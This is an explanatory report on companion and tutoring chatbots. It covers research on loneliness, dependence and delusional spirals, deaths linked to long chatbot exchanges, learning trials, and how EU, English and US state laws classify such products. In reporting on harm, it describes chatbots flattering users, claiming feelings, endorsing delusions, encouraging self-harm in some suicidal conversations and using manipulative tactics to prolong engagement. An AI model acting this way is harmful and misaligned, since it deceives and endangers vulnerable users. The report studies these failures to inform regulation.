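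The same two institutions also studied ordinary use in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). They used automated classifiers to search more than three million conversations for signs of loneliness, affection or dependence, and surveyed 4,076 users. Most users in the sample had fairly neutral or practical conversations, and a small number of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. An average across all users could therefore look reassuring even if a minority were in trouble.

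However, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a trial in which word games had proved more habit-forming than a companion four weeks after the trial ended. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reports that one study of companion users identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than others but scored higher on problematic use. Whether such users have been harmed depends on what the habit displaces and on what happens if the provider changes or closes the service.

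### Does heavy use cause isolation?

Suppose a man loses his wife, sees less of their friends and begins talking to a companion chatbot for two hours every night. A survey would record that he was lonely and used the chatbot heavily. The chatbot may have made him lonelier, his loneliness may have led him to the chatbot, or his bereavement may have caused both.

The MIT and OpenAI trial does not settle the question. The researchers randomly assigned people a type of chatbot but let them choose how long to talk, so people whose month was going badly may have talked more. The analysis adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but not for later events such as a quarrel or an illness. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain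 either change.

Surveys that question the same people repeatedly can at least show which change came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year, surveying them four times (Association for Psychological Science, *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*). When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increases in social chatbot use predicted increases in loneliness. On a broader and more stable measure, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. Their results fit a cycle in which loneliness and chatbot use increase each other, but the evidence is stronger that lonely people turn to chatbots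 than that chatbots make them lonelier.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the app intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship later and to confide in it more, even if they had not come for company. Those who were still heavily engaged after a year spent less time with other people in person and reported lower well-being. The associations were small. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether using the chatbot reduced that time or whether people who already had less company used the chatbot more. Nearly 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform.

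Vulnerable users may fare worse. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with small social networks who sought emotional support from companion chatbots had lower well-being. This finding is also a correlation, and people who were already struggling would be the most likely to seek support.

The randomised trials are less alarming than the surveys. Warmth made no difference to social health in Kirk's trial, and the comparison with word games found no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. But both trials followed people for only weeks, which is probably too short to show whether a companion slowly crowds out friendships.

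### Who benefits

Talking to a companion chatbot can make a lonely person feel better straight away. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to talk to a companion, talk to another person, watch videos or do nothing. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as the human partner and more than the videos. In a second experiment, people who used a companion daily for a week felt less lonely after their sessions throughout the week. Feeling heard explained more of the benefit than the chatbot's conversational skill did. Participants underestimated how much the companion would help.

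A trial at the University of British Columbia found less benefit over a slightly longer period. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how researchers assigned 296 first-term students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI friend or write one sentence in a journal, every day for two weeks. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot improved students' mood more than the journal did, and the study found no sign that it made anyone lonelier.

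The two results are compatible if a companion eases loneliness for an evening without giving the person anyone new to rely on. New students are also surrounded by possible friends, and Dunn, the senior researcher on that trial too, suggests that a companion might do more for isolated people, such as the elderly. The Stanford finding about users with small networks suggests the opposite, and settling the question would take a trial among isolated people.

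Users report benefits that loneliness scales don't measure. Some rehearse difficult conversations with a companion before having them with a person, according to Goutbeek, and many say that it encourages them to seek company. Fraser and colleagues find little support for the stereotype that users are socially deficient and conclude that companions often supplement human relationships. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, concludes that the same system can intensify whatever emotional state a user brings to it, with good, neutral or bad results. People who volunteer to discuss a relationship are not a representative sample of users, but their accounts are evidence against treating every attachment as harmful.

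Trials of therapy chatbots provide stronger evidence, but therapy chatbots are a different product from companion chatbots. In one trial, American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved significantly more using a generative chatbot than similar people on a waiting list. The trial compared the chatbot with no treatment, and its result does not apply to apps that sell romantic companionship.

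### Delusions and self-harm

A delusion is a fixed belief that a person keeps despite clear evidence against it. If someone tells a friend that they have discovered faster-than-light travel, the friend will probably express doubt. A sycophantic chatbot may instead praise the discovery and propose next steps, which makes the person more confident and prompts a bolder claim. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model of this loop, in which even a user who weighs evidence perfectly can spiral into a false belief. The model shows that this can happen but doesn't estimate how often it does. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that the user's existing vulnerability and pattern of use combine with the chatbot's flattery and factual errors.

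*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of such conversations. It examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched those of human readers 78% of the time. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and in 21% the chatbot claimed or implied that it had feelings or consciousness. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or it may have been more likely to develop during long conversations.

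The researchers checked by hand every message that the model had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in about 10%. Users expressed violent thoughts towards others in 82 messages. The paper gives two figures, 17% and 33%, for how often the chatbot encouraged these thoughts. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

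Psychiatrists have begun to publish individual cases, and in each there is another possible cause:

- Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradicted medical advice. He had taken a substance that can itself bring on psychosis.
- Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, reports on a 13-year-old girl with hallucinations and delusions of grandeur. Over three months and thousands of messages, a chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and had not slept for a week.
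- Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who improved little on medication while he spent most evenings alone with a chatbot. He was already psychotic when treatment began.

*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that case reports cannot show that a chatbot caused or worsened an illness. Such reports can still document chatbots confirming delusions that a clinician would have questioned, and the logs that Moore's team collected do so in much greater detail.

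### What is known about the deaths

Several deaths have followed long exchanges with chatbots. Fraser and colleagues list Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after a sustained romantic exchange with a Character.AI persona, and a Belgian father who died after a chatbot on the Chai app reinforced his suicidal thoughts. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder who provoked police into killing him after ChatGPT told him he should be angry. It also describes a 56-year-old who killed his mother and himself. He had posted conversations online in which ChatGPT appeared to endorse his belief that she had poisoned him.

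It is established that Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, had talked with ChatGPT for months. Morrin and colleagues report more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. His parents' complaint against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, gave him guidance on methods and encouraged his final plan. Even a complete and undisputed transcript would not show whether he would have lived without the chatbot, and courts and doctors approach that question of cause differently.

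Fraser and colleagues say these incidents "do not establish general causality" but treat them as warnings because the same features recur: intense emotional exchanges, a chatbot that presents itself as a person and agrees with harmful beliefs, and no effective interruption or referral to human help. They consider such deaths rare relative to the number of users but probably under-reported, since coroners and clinicians seldom record whether someone had been talking to a chatbot.

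### How common are these conversations?

Nobody has a reliable count of the people chatbots have harmed. The best figures describe conversations in which harm is possible. Fraser and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT use involves suicidal thoughts or intent. With roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, that comes to 1.2 million people a week. Many of them would have been suicidal anyway, and the conversation may have helped some of them. But with so many suicidal people using the chatbot, even a small rate of bad replies would affect many of them.

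Counts of delusional episodes are far smaller and less complete. The Human Line Project, a support group for people who report emotional harm from AI, had documented almost 300 cases when *Sycophantic Chatbots* went to press. Moore's team cites a search of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have contributed to harm. Both figures depend on someone noticing and recording the chatbot use, so neither can be used to calculate a rate.

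### Why the law has trouble seeing this harm

Suppose a companion chatbot asks a student about her day, remembers her exam, says it missed her and offers to keep her company when she can't sleep. A reviewer would approve each of these messages. Eight weeks later she is going to bed at four in the morning, has stopped answering her friends and is failing her course. Most legal rules apply to a specific event, such as a false statement, a dangerous instruction or a faulty part, and her case involves no such event.

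Safety tests have the same limitation. Morrin and colleagues, most of them clinicians, note that the usual tests score a single reply or a conversation of about five exchanges, while harmful spirals often develop over hundreds of exchanges across days or weeks. Long conversations can also weaken a chatbot's safeguards. OpenAI tested replies about suicide and self-harm over 40 turns and found that its August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable answers as the conversation grew longer. A version from October did not show this decline, so developers can reduce the problem once they measure it.

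Longer tests would still examine only the text. Two people can write the same words in very different states of mind, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. Morrin and colleagues therefore also want researchers to record whether the person becomes more certain, still considers contrary evidence, feels a stronger urge to continue the conversation, and sleeps that night.

Rules about single messages can also do harm. The simplest safeguard is to end the conversation when a user mentions suicide. Morrin and colleagues warn that in psychotherapy an abrupt ending is associated with worse outcomes, and that on crisis lines a lost connection can interrupt a caller's recovery. They do not claim that chatbot refusals have the same effect, and nobody has properly tested whether they do.

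A regulator looking for a pattern would need weeks of records showing how long someone talks, at what hours, and how the chatbot responds when they try to stop. Providers hold those records. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymised reports of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers and public health authorities. Their own study depended on users and families willing to hand over the logs.

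## How should chatbots that teach be classified?

Teaching chatbots are meant to change what students believe, so a regulator cannot treat a changed belief as a sign of harm. The danger is that students stop reasoning for themselves, or pick up errors and slanted accounts from a source they trust. Trials show that similar models can raise or lower what students can do on their own. The effect seems to depend largely on whether the software gives hints or answers and on how teachers use it. Existing law mostly depends on other facts, such as whether the software grades students, who controls their records and whether the product resembles a companion.

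### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) tested two chatbots on nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each maths session, pupils first solved practice problems with their notes and textbook. One randomly chosen group also had a plain chatbot that worked like ChatGPT. Another had a guarded tutor, built on the same GPT-4 model, that offered hints designed by teachers, and a third had no AI. Everyone then took an exam without any help.

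Compared with pupils who had only notes and a textbook, those who used the plain chatbot scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower on the exam. Those who used the guarded tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same on the exam. A company could truthfully advertise the 127% gain even though the tutor hardly changed how well pupils did on their own.

Bastani and colleagues found that pupils often asked the plain chatbot for solutions and copied them, and didn't notice that they were learning less. Satisfaction surveys and scores earned with the chatbot's help would therefore not have revealed the problem. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a weaker version of the same pattern among 153 students learning to write mathematical proofs. Early access to AI raised their homework scores by 2.56 points but made no significant difference to their scores on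 a midterm exam taken without AI.

Plain chatbots do not always reduce learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations (SD) higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and 0.21 SD higher a week later. The gain lasted among students who asked for explanations and faded among those who had the AI write for them. This contrast is weaker evidence than the overall gain, because students chose how to use the AI and only 9% of AI users used it only to write for them.

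The difference from Turkey may be partly due to the task. A pupil who copies the answer to a maths problem skips the step the exam will test, but a student who asks what gene editing is still has to read the explanation.

### Trials in ordinary courses

The largest gain in a school trial reported in 2026 came from Sierra Leone. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in which some teachers used the company's chatbot in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks and others taught as usual. In the chatbot lessons, the teacher introduced the lesson, pupils worked in pairs with the chatbot, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the year group to about the 60th percentile.

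Google was testing its own product, although an outside firm wrote and administered the exams. The margin of error is also wide, from almost no effect to nearly half a standard deviation. Pupils who were already good at maths gained most, so the programme could widen the gap between them and weaker pupils.

Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, found much smaller gains over two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Randomly chosen year groups used Khan Academy and its tutor, Khanmigo, in daily sessions for pupils who had fallen behind in maths. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year, about what other research would predict from Khan Academy's exercises without AI. Nearly every pupil tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

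In the most worrying result, University of Maryland students with access to an AI assistant on their course websites finished with grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students without it whose instructors taught the same course. They also participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, covered 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors.

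But Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access opened the assistant even once, and argues that so little use could not plausibly cause so large a loss. If those students accounted for the whole drop, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 SD on average (0.37 ÷ 0.15), enough to take a mid-ranked student almost to the bottom of the class. Simply offering the assistant may have changed how people taught or studied, or encouraged students to use other AI tools. With only 30 instructors, the two groups may also have differed by chance. The university's provost said the study had produced no clear findings, according to Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, and the university has held back a wider release.

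A larger university trial, reported in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), tested AI tools that instructors designed for their own classes, including practice tutors, coaches that asked questions and role-play exercises. It involved 7,200 students, mostly in applied science and mathematics. Scores on supervised exams were 0.26 to 0.32 SD higher than in classes that had to wait a term. The researchers could not tell which tools worked best. Designing a tool may also have made instructors rethink their courses, so the result supports the combination of teacher and tool more than it supports any particular chatbot.

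### Why the results differ

The chatbots had different instructions and roles in the course. In Sierra Leone, only 2% of the chatbot's messages gave a direct solution, and a teacher decided when pupils would use it. In Maryland, the assistant gave direct answers unless an instructor switched it to a tutoring mode, and only two instructors had it in that mode at the end of the term. About three-quarters of the Maryland students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for comments on their own work.

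The comparison groups also differed. Pupils in Tennessee's comparison group were already using maths software in small groups, whereas Sierra Leone has a shortage of qualified teachers, so a chatbot had more to add. Researchers in Maryland used final grades, which reflect participation and an instructor's marking as well as knowledge. None of these trials lasted long enough to show how years of use affect a pupil's ability to reason.

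A legal class that treated every educational chatbot as equally risky would fit the evidence badly, because the same model can harm students when it gives them answers and help them when a teacher has planned the lesson around it. A school can switch between these uses without buying new software.

### What pupils come to believe

Some errors in AI feedback are easy to spot. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of AI feedback on statistics exams, found feedback that mentioned birds and fish on a question about cats and dogs. Other errors were in convincing explanations, where a student would struggle to recognise them. The researchers expected these harder-to-spot errors to do more lasting damage but did not measure what students went on to believe.

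Pupils may also blame themselves for a chatbot's mistake. In interviews for *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025), many Chinese middle-school pupils attributed wrong answers to how they had used the chatbot and tried rewording the question. Rewording can improve an answer, but it is a poor habit if the chatbot lacks the information to answer.

Supervision catches some errors, at least in maths. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that human tutors in British schools checked each message Google's model drafted and approved the vast majority without changes. Pupils did at least as well as those taught by humans alone. But a supervisor can check an equation in seconds, and can't check as quickly whether an account of a war or a tax is fair.

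An explanation can state the facts correctly and still be slanted. *AIriskEval-edu* (2026) is a collection of 1,639 explanations from simulated teachers. In one, written for nine- and ten-year-olds, the teacher correctly explains the US constitutional rule against housing soldiers in people's homes, but then calls it an outdated restriction that hinders national defence. Annotators marked 110 of the explanations as ideologically biased. This doesn't show how often real tutors are biased, because the researchers deliberately gave some of the simulated teachers faults.

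There is very little evidence on how chatbots affect pupils' opinions. The classroom trials measured test scores and grades, and the large persuasion experiments recruited adults who knew that they were discussing politics. A pupil expects a tutor to teach, has less knowledge to argue with and may have to repeat the tutor's version in an exam. These are reasons to expect a stronger effect on pupils than on adults, but neither set of studies tested this. Relying on the chatbot increases the risk, because a pupil who lets it do the reasoning gets less practice in noticing when it is wrong.

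### The AI Act covers marking more clearly than teaching

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties, short of a ban, on "high-risk" systems. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes four in education and vocational training:

- deciding who gains admission to an institution, or assigning people to one
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a person's learning
- assessing what level of education a person will receive or be able to reach
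- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests.

From 2 December 2027, providers of such systems must manage risks, keep technical records and allow for human oversight, among other duties. The original start date was 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed it. As of December 2026, a provider can sell a grading system in the EU without meeting these requirements.

The list reflects a concern about decisions that shape a person's education and career. A homework helper that explains fractions to a child at home makes no such decision, so the Act would probably require little more than telling the child that it is an AI. For the same reason, the list would leave out the plain chatbot in the Turkish experiment, even though it lowered exam scores, but would cover an automatic marker that did no teaching.

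Adaptive tutors are harder to classify. A tutor that marks a pupil's answers at school and uses the results to choose her next exercise seems to be evaluating learning outcomes to steer learning. A provider could argue that the tutor only organises practice, and that the Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, however, and a tutor that tracks each pupil's strengths and weaknesses may well do that.

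A chatbot's classification depends on its intended purpose, but a school can change that purpose. If teachers begin using a general assistant to grade coursework, the school may take on the provider's duties because it has turned an ordinary product into a high-risk one.

### England's standards come closest to the harm

England's Department for Education published product safety standards for generative AI in January 2026, expanding a set of expectations from the year before. The standards address influence much more directly than the AI Act does. Under those on cognitive development, suppliers should guard against pupils letting AI do their thinking, for example by having it offer help in stages before giving a full answer. The two chatbots in Turkey differed in a similar way.

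The standards also cover emotional and social development. Suppliers should avoid designs that encourage emotional dependence or suggest that the software has feelings or is a person. They should also avoid manipulating pupils through flattery, deception or techniques that keep them using a product for the supplier's commercial benefit. A factually accurate product could still fail these requirements.

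The standards are weak on enforcement. They are guidance for suppliers and schools, with no fines, and have most influence when a school is deciding what to buy. They have little effect on a general assistant that a pupil uses on a phone at home. They also leave schools to judge whether a supplier's safeguards work, which even the researchers in these trials found difficult to establish.

### American law protects the records

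The main US student privacy law, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974, controls who may see students' education records at schools and universities that receive federal education money. A school can share records with a tutoring company without asking each parent's permission, as long as the company does work that school staff would otherwise do and the school keeps direct control over how the company uses the records. The company may not pass the records on for its own purposes.

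A second federal law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, generally requires online services aimed at children to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law, has long accepted a school's consent in place of a parent's when the company uses the information only for education.

Many states add their own rules. California, for example, bars online services designed and marketed for schools from selling pupils' information or using it for targeted advertising. The law does not cover general assistants, so a pupil's conversation with a school's tutoring chatbot can have more protection than the same conversation with ChatGPT at home.

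These laws could stop a company from using a pupil's worries to sell her something. They set no standard for what a tutor teaches, whether it flatters her or whether she learns anything, so a tutor that protects every record could still leave its pupils worse at algebra.

Schools can fill some of the gap by including terms in their software contracts that the privacy laws leave out. The trials suggest some possible terms. A school could require the tutoring mode to be the default, which it was not in Maryland, and ask for evidence from exams that pupils took without the software. It could also insist on records of use, since the Tennessee and Maryland studies show that a school can't learn much about what pupils are doing just from knowing that they have access.

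### Companion laws may catch tutors by accident

The Future of Privacy Forum warns that state laws on companion chatbots may cover tutoring tools, even when companionship is not their main function, if the laws define companions by what the software can do. Many bills exempt customer service, research assistants and workplace productivity tools, but a school tutor does not clearly fit any of these exemptions.

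California's law, in force since January 2026, follows this pattern and has no specific exemption for education. A provider might argue that its tutor is a productivity tool, but that argument is stronger for software that summarises a textbook than for software that asks a child about her day. The Future of Privacy Forum also notes that many proposals don't say whether an exemption depends on a product's primary purpose, which makes it unclear how they apply to products with several functions.

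### One friendly tutor under each regime

Suppose a company sells schools a maths tutoring chatbot called Pip. Pip has a cheerful cartoon face, greets a 13-year-old by name and remembers that she panicked before her last test. It asks how she is feeling and chats with her about it, then marks her practice work and chooses her next exercise.

| Regime | What decides the class | Where Pip probably falls |
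|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Whether Pip evaluates learning in an institution | High-risk, with duties from December 2027 |
| England's product standards | Whether schools use it with pupils | An educational product whose persona and emotional questions need changing or strong safeguards |
| US federal student privacy law | Whether the school controls Pip's use of its records | A school contractor |
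| California's companion law | Whether Pip can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Arguably a companion |
| New York's companion law | Whether it remembers users, raises feelings unprompted and keeps up personal conversation | A companion, unless an exemption applies |
| GUARD Act (a bill, not law) | Whether its maker designs or markets it to simulate companionship | Uncertain; the persona counts for this class and the maths against it |

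Small changes would alter how Pip is classified. If the company stopped Pip from asking about feelings, it would probably fall outside New York's definition, but California's could still apply because Pip would still be capable of a relationship. If the company sold Pip to parents for use at home, the high-risk class and the school-records law would probably no longer apply, while both companion laws would still matter. The child would then have less protection for her education and no teacher watching, even though the tutor was the same.

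Pip's name and cheerful manner matter little under the AI Act. But since February 2025 the Act has banned using AI in education to read a pupil's mood from her face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not normally cover asking her in writing how she feels.

Friendliness may also have educational value, because pupils have to use a tutor to learn from it. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a maths tutor called Goblins that a school district in Arizona offered to 6,000 pupils, who could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher. Half of the pupils solved at least two problems a week, and they later scored 0.11 SD higher in maths than similar pupils who used it less. More motivated pupils may have used it more, which could explain the difference. Liu, who studied both Goblins and Maryland's assistant, suspects that the talking teacher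 made pupils want to use it.

In the month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots, adults became more attached to the warm ones, so the warmth that brings a pupil back to her maths might also make Pip harder to give up. None of these classroom trials compared a tutor with a persona to the same tutor without one. A school district could run that comparison, then test pupils without the tutor's help at the end of the year and ask how they felt about losing it.

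## What counts as a companion chatbot in American state law?

Twelve American states have passed laws on companion chatbots, but their definitions differ. Some cover only chatbots that can keep up something like a human relationship. Others cover almost any chatbot that simulates conversation and then exempt particular uses. The second kind of law clearly covers general assistants such as ChatGPT. The first only arguably does, even though most people who seek company from AI use a general assistant.

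Companion chatbot laws are already in force in New York, California and Hawaii, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. New York added a second, much stricter law in October 2026.

### Two families of definition

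California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), contains the best-known test based on a chatbot's relationship with its user. It covers an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by being able to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". New York's 2025 law is narrower, covering systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Laws in Washington, Georgia, Hawaii, Oregon and Rhode Island use similar tests.

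The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have no relationship test. They apply to any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction" through text, audio or video, as quoted by Tobey and colleagues. Colorado further limits its law to systems that are open to the general public and whose primary function is simulating conversation, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026).

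Every state except Hawaii exempts some business or other narrow uses:

- California exempts bots used only for customer service, business operations, research or technical assistance. It also exempts video game characters that can discuss only the game, and voice-controlled speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to stir the user's emotions.
- New York's 2025 law exempts customer service bots, internal business tools, and systems that their makers primarily design and market for efficiency, research or technical help.
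- Colorado's exemptions include services limited to a "narrow and discrete topic", products made and marketed mainly for businesses, and game characters that keep to the game.

Colorado's list also reintroduces the relationship test. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) added an exemption for chat features inside other software, as long as they are not designed to simulate emotional companionship or encourage emotional dependence. The maker of a recipe app with a chat window therefore has to consider companionship, even though it is not part of Colorado's main definition.

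New York's second law, S9051B, puts the state in the broad family for minors. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) covers any generative system with a text or voice interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". The table applies S9051B and one law from each family to four products.

| Product | California's SB 243 | Colorado's act | New York's S9051B |
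|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated companion app | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| General assistant with memory | Probably covered | Covered | Covered |
| Customer service bot that discusses only orders | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Video game character that discusses only the game | Exempt | Exempt | Covered if its replies are AI-generated |

General-purpose assistants are the hardest to classify. ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, concludes that SB 243 will cover many of these models because it depends on what a system can do, not what it is intended for. Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect* more cautiously describes companions as chatbots designed to engage users socially, and warns that the line may be unclear for products with several uses. ZwillGen's reading fits the statute better, since the text says "capable" and does not mention design. An assistant that remembers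 a user's divorce and asks how she is coping can plainly sustain a relationship. With its memory switched off, the same assistant might fall outside California's definition but would still meet Colorado's.

New York's 2025 law could easily fail to cover ChatGPT. A provider could point out that its assistant rarely asks about feelings unprompted, or that it markets the product for research and productivity. S9051B rules out both arguments where minors are concerned, because it exempts research tools only if the chatbot cannot respond on other topics.

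Customer service bots can lose their exemption too. Many companies build them by instructing a general model to discuss only the company's products. If a customer can still get such a bot to talk about his loneliness, New York's exemption no longer applies. California's exemption depends on what the bot is used for, so the company has a better argument that it still applies there.

A lot of money depends on these boundaries, and companies lobby over them. McQue (2026) reported in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies were trying to get safety rules written to exempt some of their main products.

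### What providers must do

All 12 laws require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI. California requires this for adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Providers there must always tell known minors, and must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. New York's 2025 law requires a notice to every user at least once a day and again in chats that last more than three hours, according to the New York State Senate. Washington also requires providers to stop their chatbots from claiming to anyone that they are human.

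All 12 also require a protocol for conversations about suicide or self-harm. The chatbot must detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm and refer them to a crisis service. In most states, a provider may not offer a chatbot without such a protocol. Some states extend the requirement to eating disorders or violence against others. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require further steps when someone shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. In Oregon, the provider must use clinical expertise to decide what the chatbot does if a user remains suicidal after receiving a hotline number.

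Ten of the laws, but not New York's 2025 law or Rhode Island's, add limits for minors. Providers generally have to block sexual content, prevent emotional manipulation and avoid rewards that keep children talking, and many must give parents control over privacy settings and screen time. California's original law requires much less. It calls for reasonable measures against sexual images and against telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct, but does not mention emotional dependence. A second California law, from September 2026, adds risk assessments and independent audits.

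Several states also forbid chatbots from posing as mental health professionals, and others have separate laws on therapy bots. Colorado also forbids them from posing as doctors, lawyers or dietitians.

The laws also differ in their remedies. In California, an injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If a court counted each missed reminder as a violation, a provider could owe $50,000 for missing 50 reminders to one child.

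### Reasonable measures or foreseeable capability

Most of the duties towards minors require "reasonable measures", so a provider's liability depends on how hard it tried. Wilson (2026), in *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado*, reported that parents consider this too weak because "reasonable" and "technically feasible" let companies decide how much protection children get.

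Connecticut uses a different test. A provider may not offer a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Tobey and colleagues note that Connecticut lists more of these interactions than other states do. The list includes offering mental health services, with tightly defined exceptions.

The two legal standards can lead to different results when a safeguard works nearly all the time. A provider might test its chatbot in 10,000 simulated conversations and find that it urges a child to keep secrets from her parents in three of them. Under a reasonable-measures law, the provider could defend itself by showing that it tested thoroughly, fixed what it could and kept monitoring. In Connecticut, the same test results would be evidence that the harm was foreseeable, and the provider might have to keep minors off the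 product.

This gives children more protection, but it is hard to apply to language models. Their replies vary between conversations, and persistent users can often get around safeguards, so almost any general assistant can give a harmful reply. A literal reading of the test could exclude minors from nearly all of them. California's governor vetoed a bill with a similar test in October 2025, warning that it might have this effect. The test could also discourage providers from looking for problems. Connecticut's courts could avoid both results by reading "reasonably foreseeable" to exclude rare failures, but they would then again have to judge how well the provider had tested.

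### New York's twelve banned features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, about nine weeks later. Most earlier laws tell providers to add notices or safeguards. S9051B bans features of the conversation itself when the user is under 18. A chatbot may not:

1. suggest that it is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or feels human emotions
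2. claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, or the role of an authority figure
3. present replies as its own opinions, or make emotional appeals
4. flatter the user or engage in sycophancy
5. raise the user's emotions beyond directly answering a prompt
6. use personal or health information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before
7. deceive minors about being a machine without feelings
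8. promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
9. encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from professionals and suitable adults
10. put keeping the user engaged ahead of its safety guardrails
11. produce or facilitate sexually explicit material
12. simulate companionship, or deceive minors, in any other way that the attorney general identifies by regulation.

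Much of this list matches the evidence on harm. Experiments have linked sycophancy to worse judgement in quarrels and relationship-seeking models to stronger attachment. The list also applies to general assistants, which a ban limited to companion apps would not have covered.

It may still not cover the most effective way of keeping someone in a conversation. In De Freitas's experiment on goodbyes, people stayed longer when the chatbot hinted that it had something more to say than when it pleaded that it needed them. The plea is plainly an emotional appeal, but the hint doesn't mention feelings or a relationship, so a regulator would have to argue that using it put engagement ahead of safety.

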